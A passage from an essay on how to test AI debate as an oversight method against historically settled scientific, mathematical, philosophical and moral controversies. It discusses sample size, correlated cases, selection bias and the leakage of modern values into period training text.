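This shows only that the judge does better than chance, which she might have done without a debate. If debate corrects her verdict on 20% of controversies and makes a correct verdict wrong on 10%, her accuracy rises by 10 percentage points. Detecting that improvement with the same risks of error takes about 180 controversies, even if the developer tests each one both with and without debate.

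The controversies also have to be independent. Holding 67 debates about drift would measure how one judge leans on one question. Different disputes can overlap as well, as drift does with the age of the ocean floor. If 100 controversies fall into 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only

100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 45

independent ones.

Training on old controversies also creates a problem that Carl Shulman described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. There is only one history, so its outcomes are connected. If a developer takes a model from 2002 and trains it on whether there was a recession in 2008, the model also learns something about unemployment in the years that followed. Settled controversies are therefore more useful for testing a model after training than for rewarding it during training.

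### Which controversies get settled

People remember outsiders like Wegener, who was right when the experts were wrong, and have mostly forgotten the outsiders who were wrong. A list of famous controversies would therefore make the experts of the time look less reliable than they were, and a judge who always voted against them would score well. To avoid this, the developer could choose disputes from reviews and textbooks of the period before looking up how they ended.

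*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) shows how someone might automate this. Its system looked for conflicts between papers published before 2021 and turned them into research questions. The researchers then compared these questions with work from 2021 to 2026. Later papers addressed every question but answered only two, one of them by refuting a published conclusion that the question assumed. At that rate, collecting 67 settled controversies would require a very large number of questions or a long wait.

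Mathematics may supply settled controversies faster. Besides finding the exponent, OpenAI resolved the unit distance conjecture, which Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes as 80 years old. But a sample made up mostly of mathematics would provide little evidence of how well debate works on ethical questions.

Philosophical questions that get settled have usually become scientific or mathematical questions first. Philosophers argued about atoms for more than two thousand years before physicists confirmed that they exist. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. John Locke thought not, while Leibniz thought it was possible. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested newly sighted children in India, who at first could not match what they saw to what they had felt. A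 developer could use the disagreement between Locke and Leibniz as a test of debate, but only because the question turned out to have an experimental answer. Success on such cases would be a good reason to trust debate about quantitative easing, where the evidence is disputed in a similar way, but a much weaker reason to trust debate about whether to lie to a dying patient.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay published by Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends a plan by Shulman that depends on this step. Developers would train several AI systems with different approaches to reasoning, such as trusting intuitions more or valuing simplicity more. They would then apply to philosophy the approach that did best on questions with checkable answers. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best approach for those questions might not be the best for philosophy. A preference for simple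 theories may work well in physics and badly in ethics, where the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

The essay also lists philosophical claims that people plausibly know already. One is that logical positivism is false. Logical positivism holds that a statement about the world is meaningless unless observation could verify it. Serious philosophers once held this view and few do now, so it could serve as a test case, but debates would then be graded against the present opinion of philosophers. Another claim is that average utilitarianism is wrong. Anyone who rejects the addition premise because it lowers average welfare might dispute that.

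Moral controversies that have ended in agreement raise the same problem. TypewriterLM's training text stops before Britain or the United States gave women the vote in national elections, so the model could judge a debate on whether women should have it. Luo and colleagues warn that modern values may have leaked into that text and would be harder to detect than modern facts. Even without a leak, a verdict for women's suffrage would show only that debate had moved a judge from 1913 towards what people believe now. Nearly everyone today would call that an improvement, but they would be relying on their own moral judgement rather than on a discovery made since 1913.
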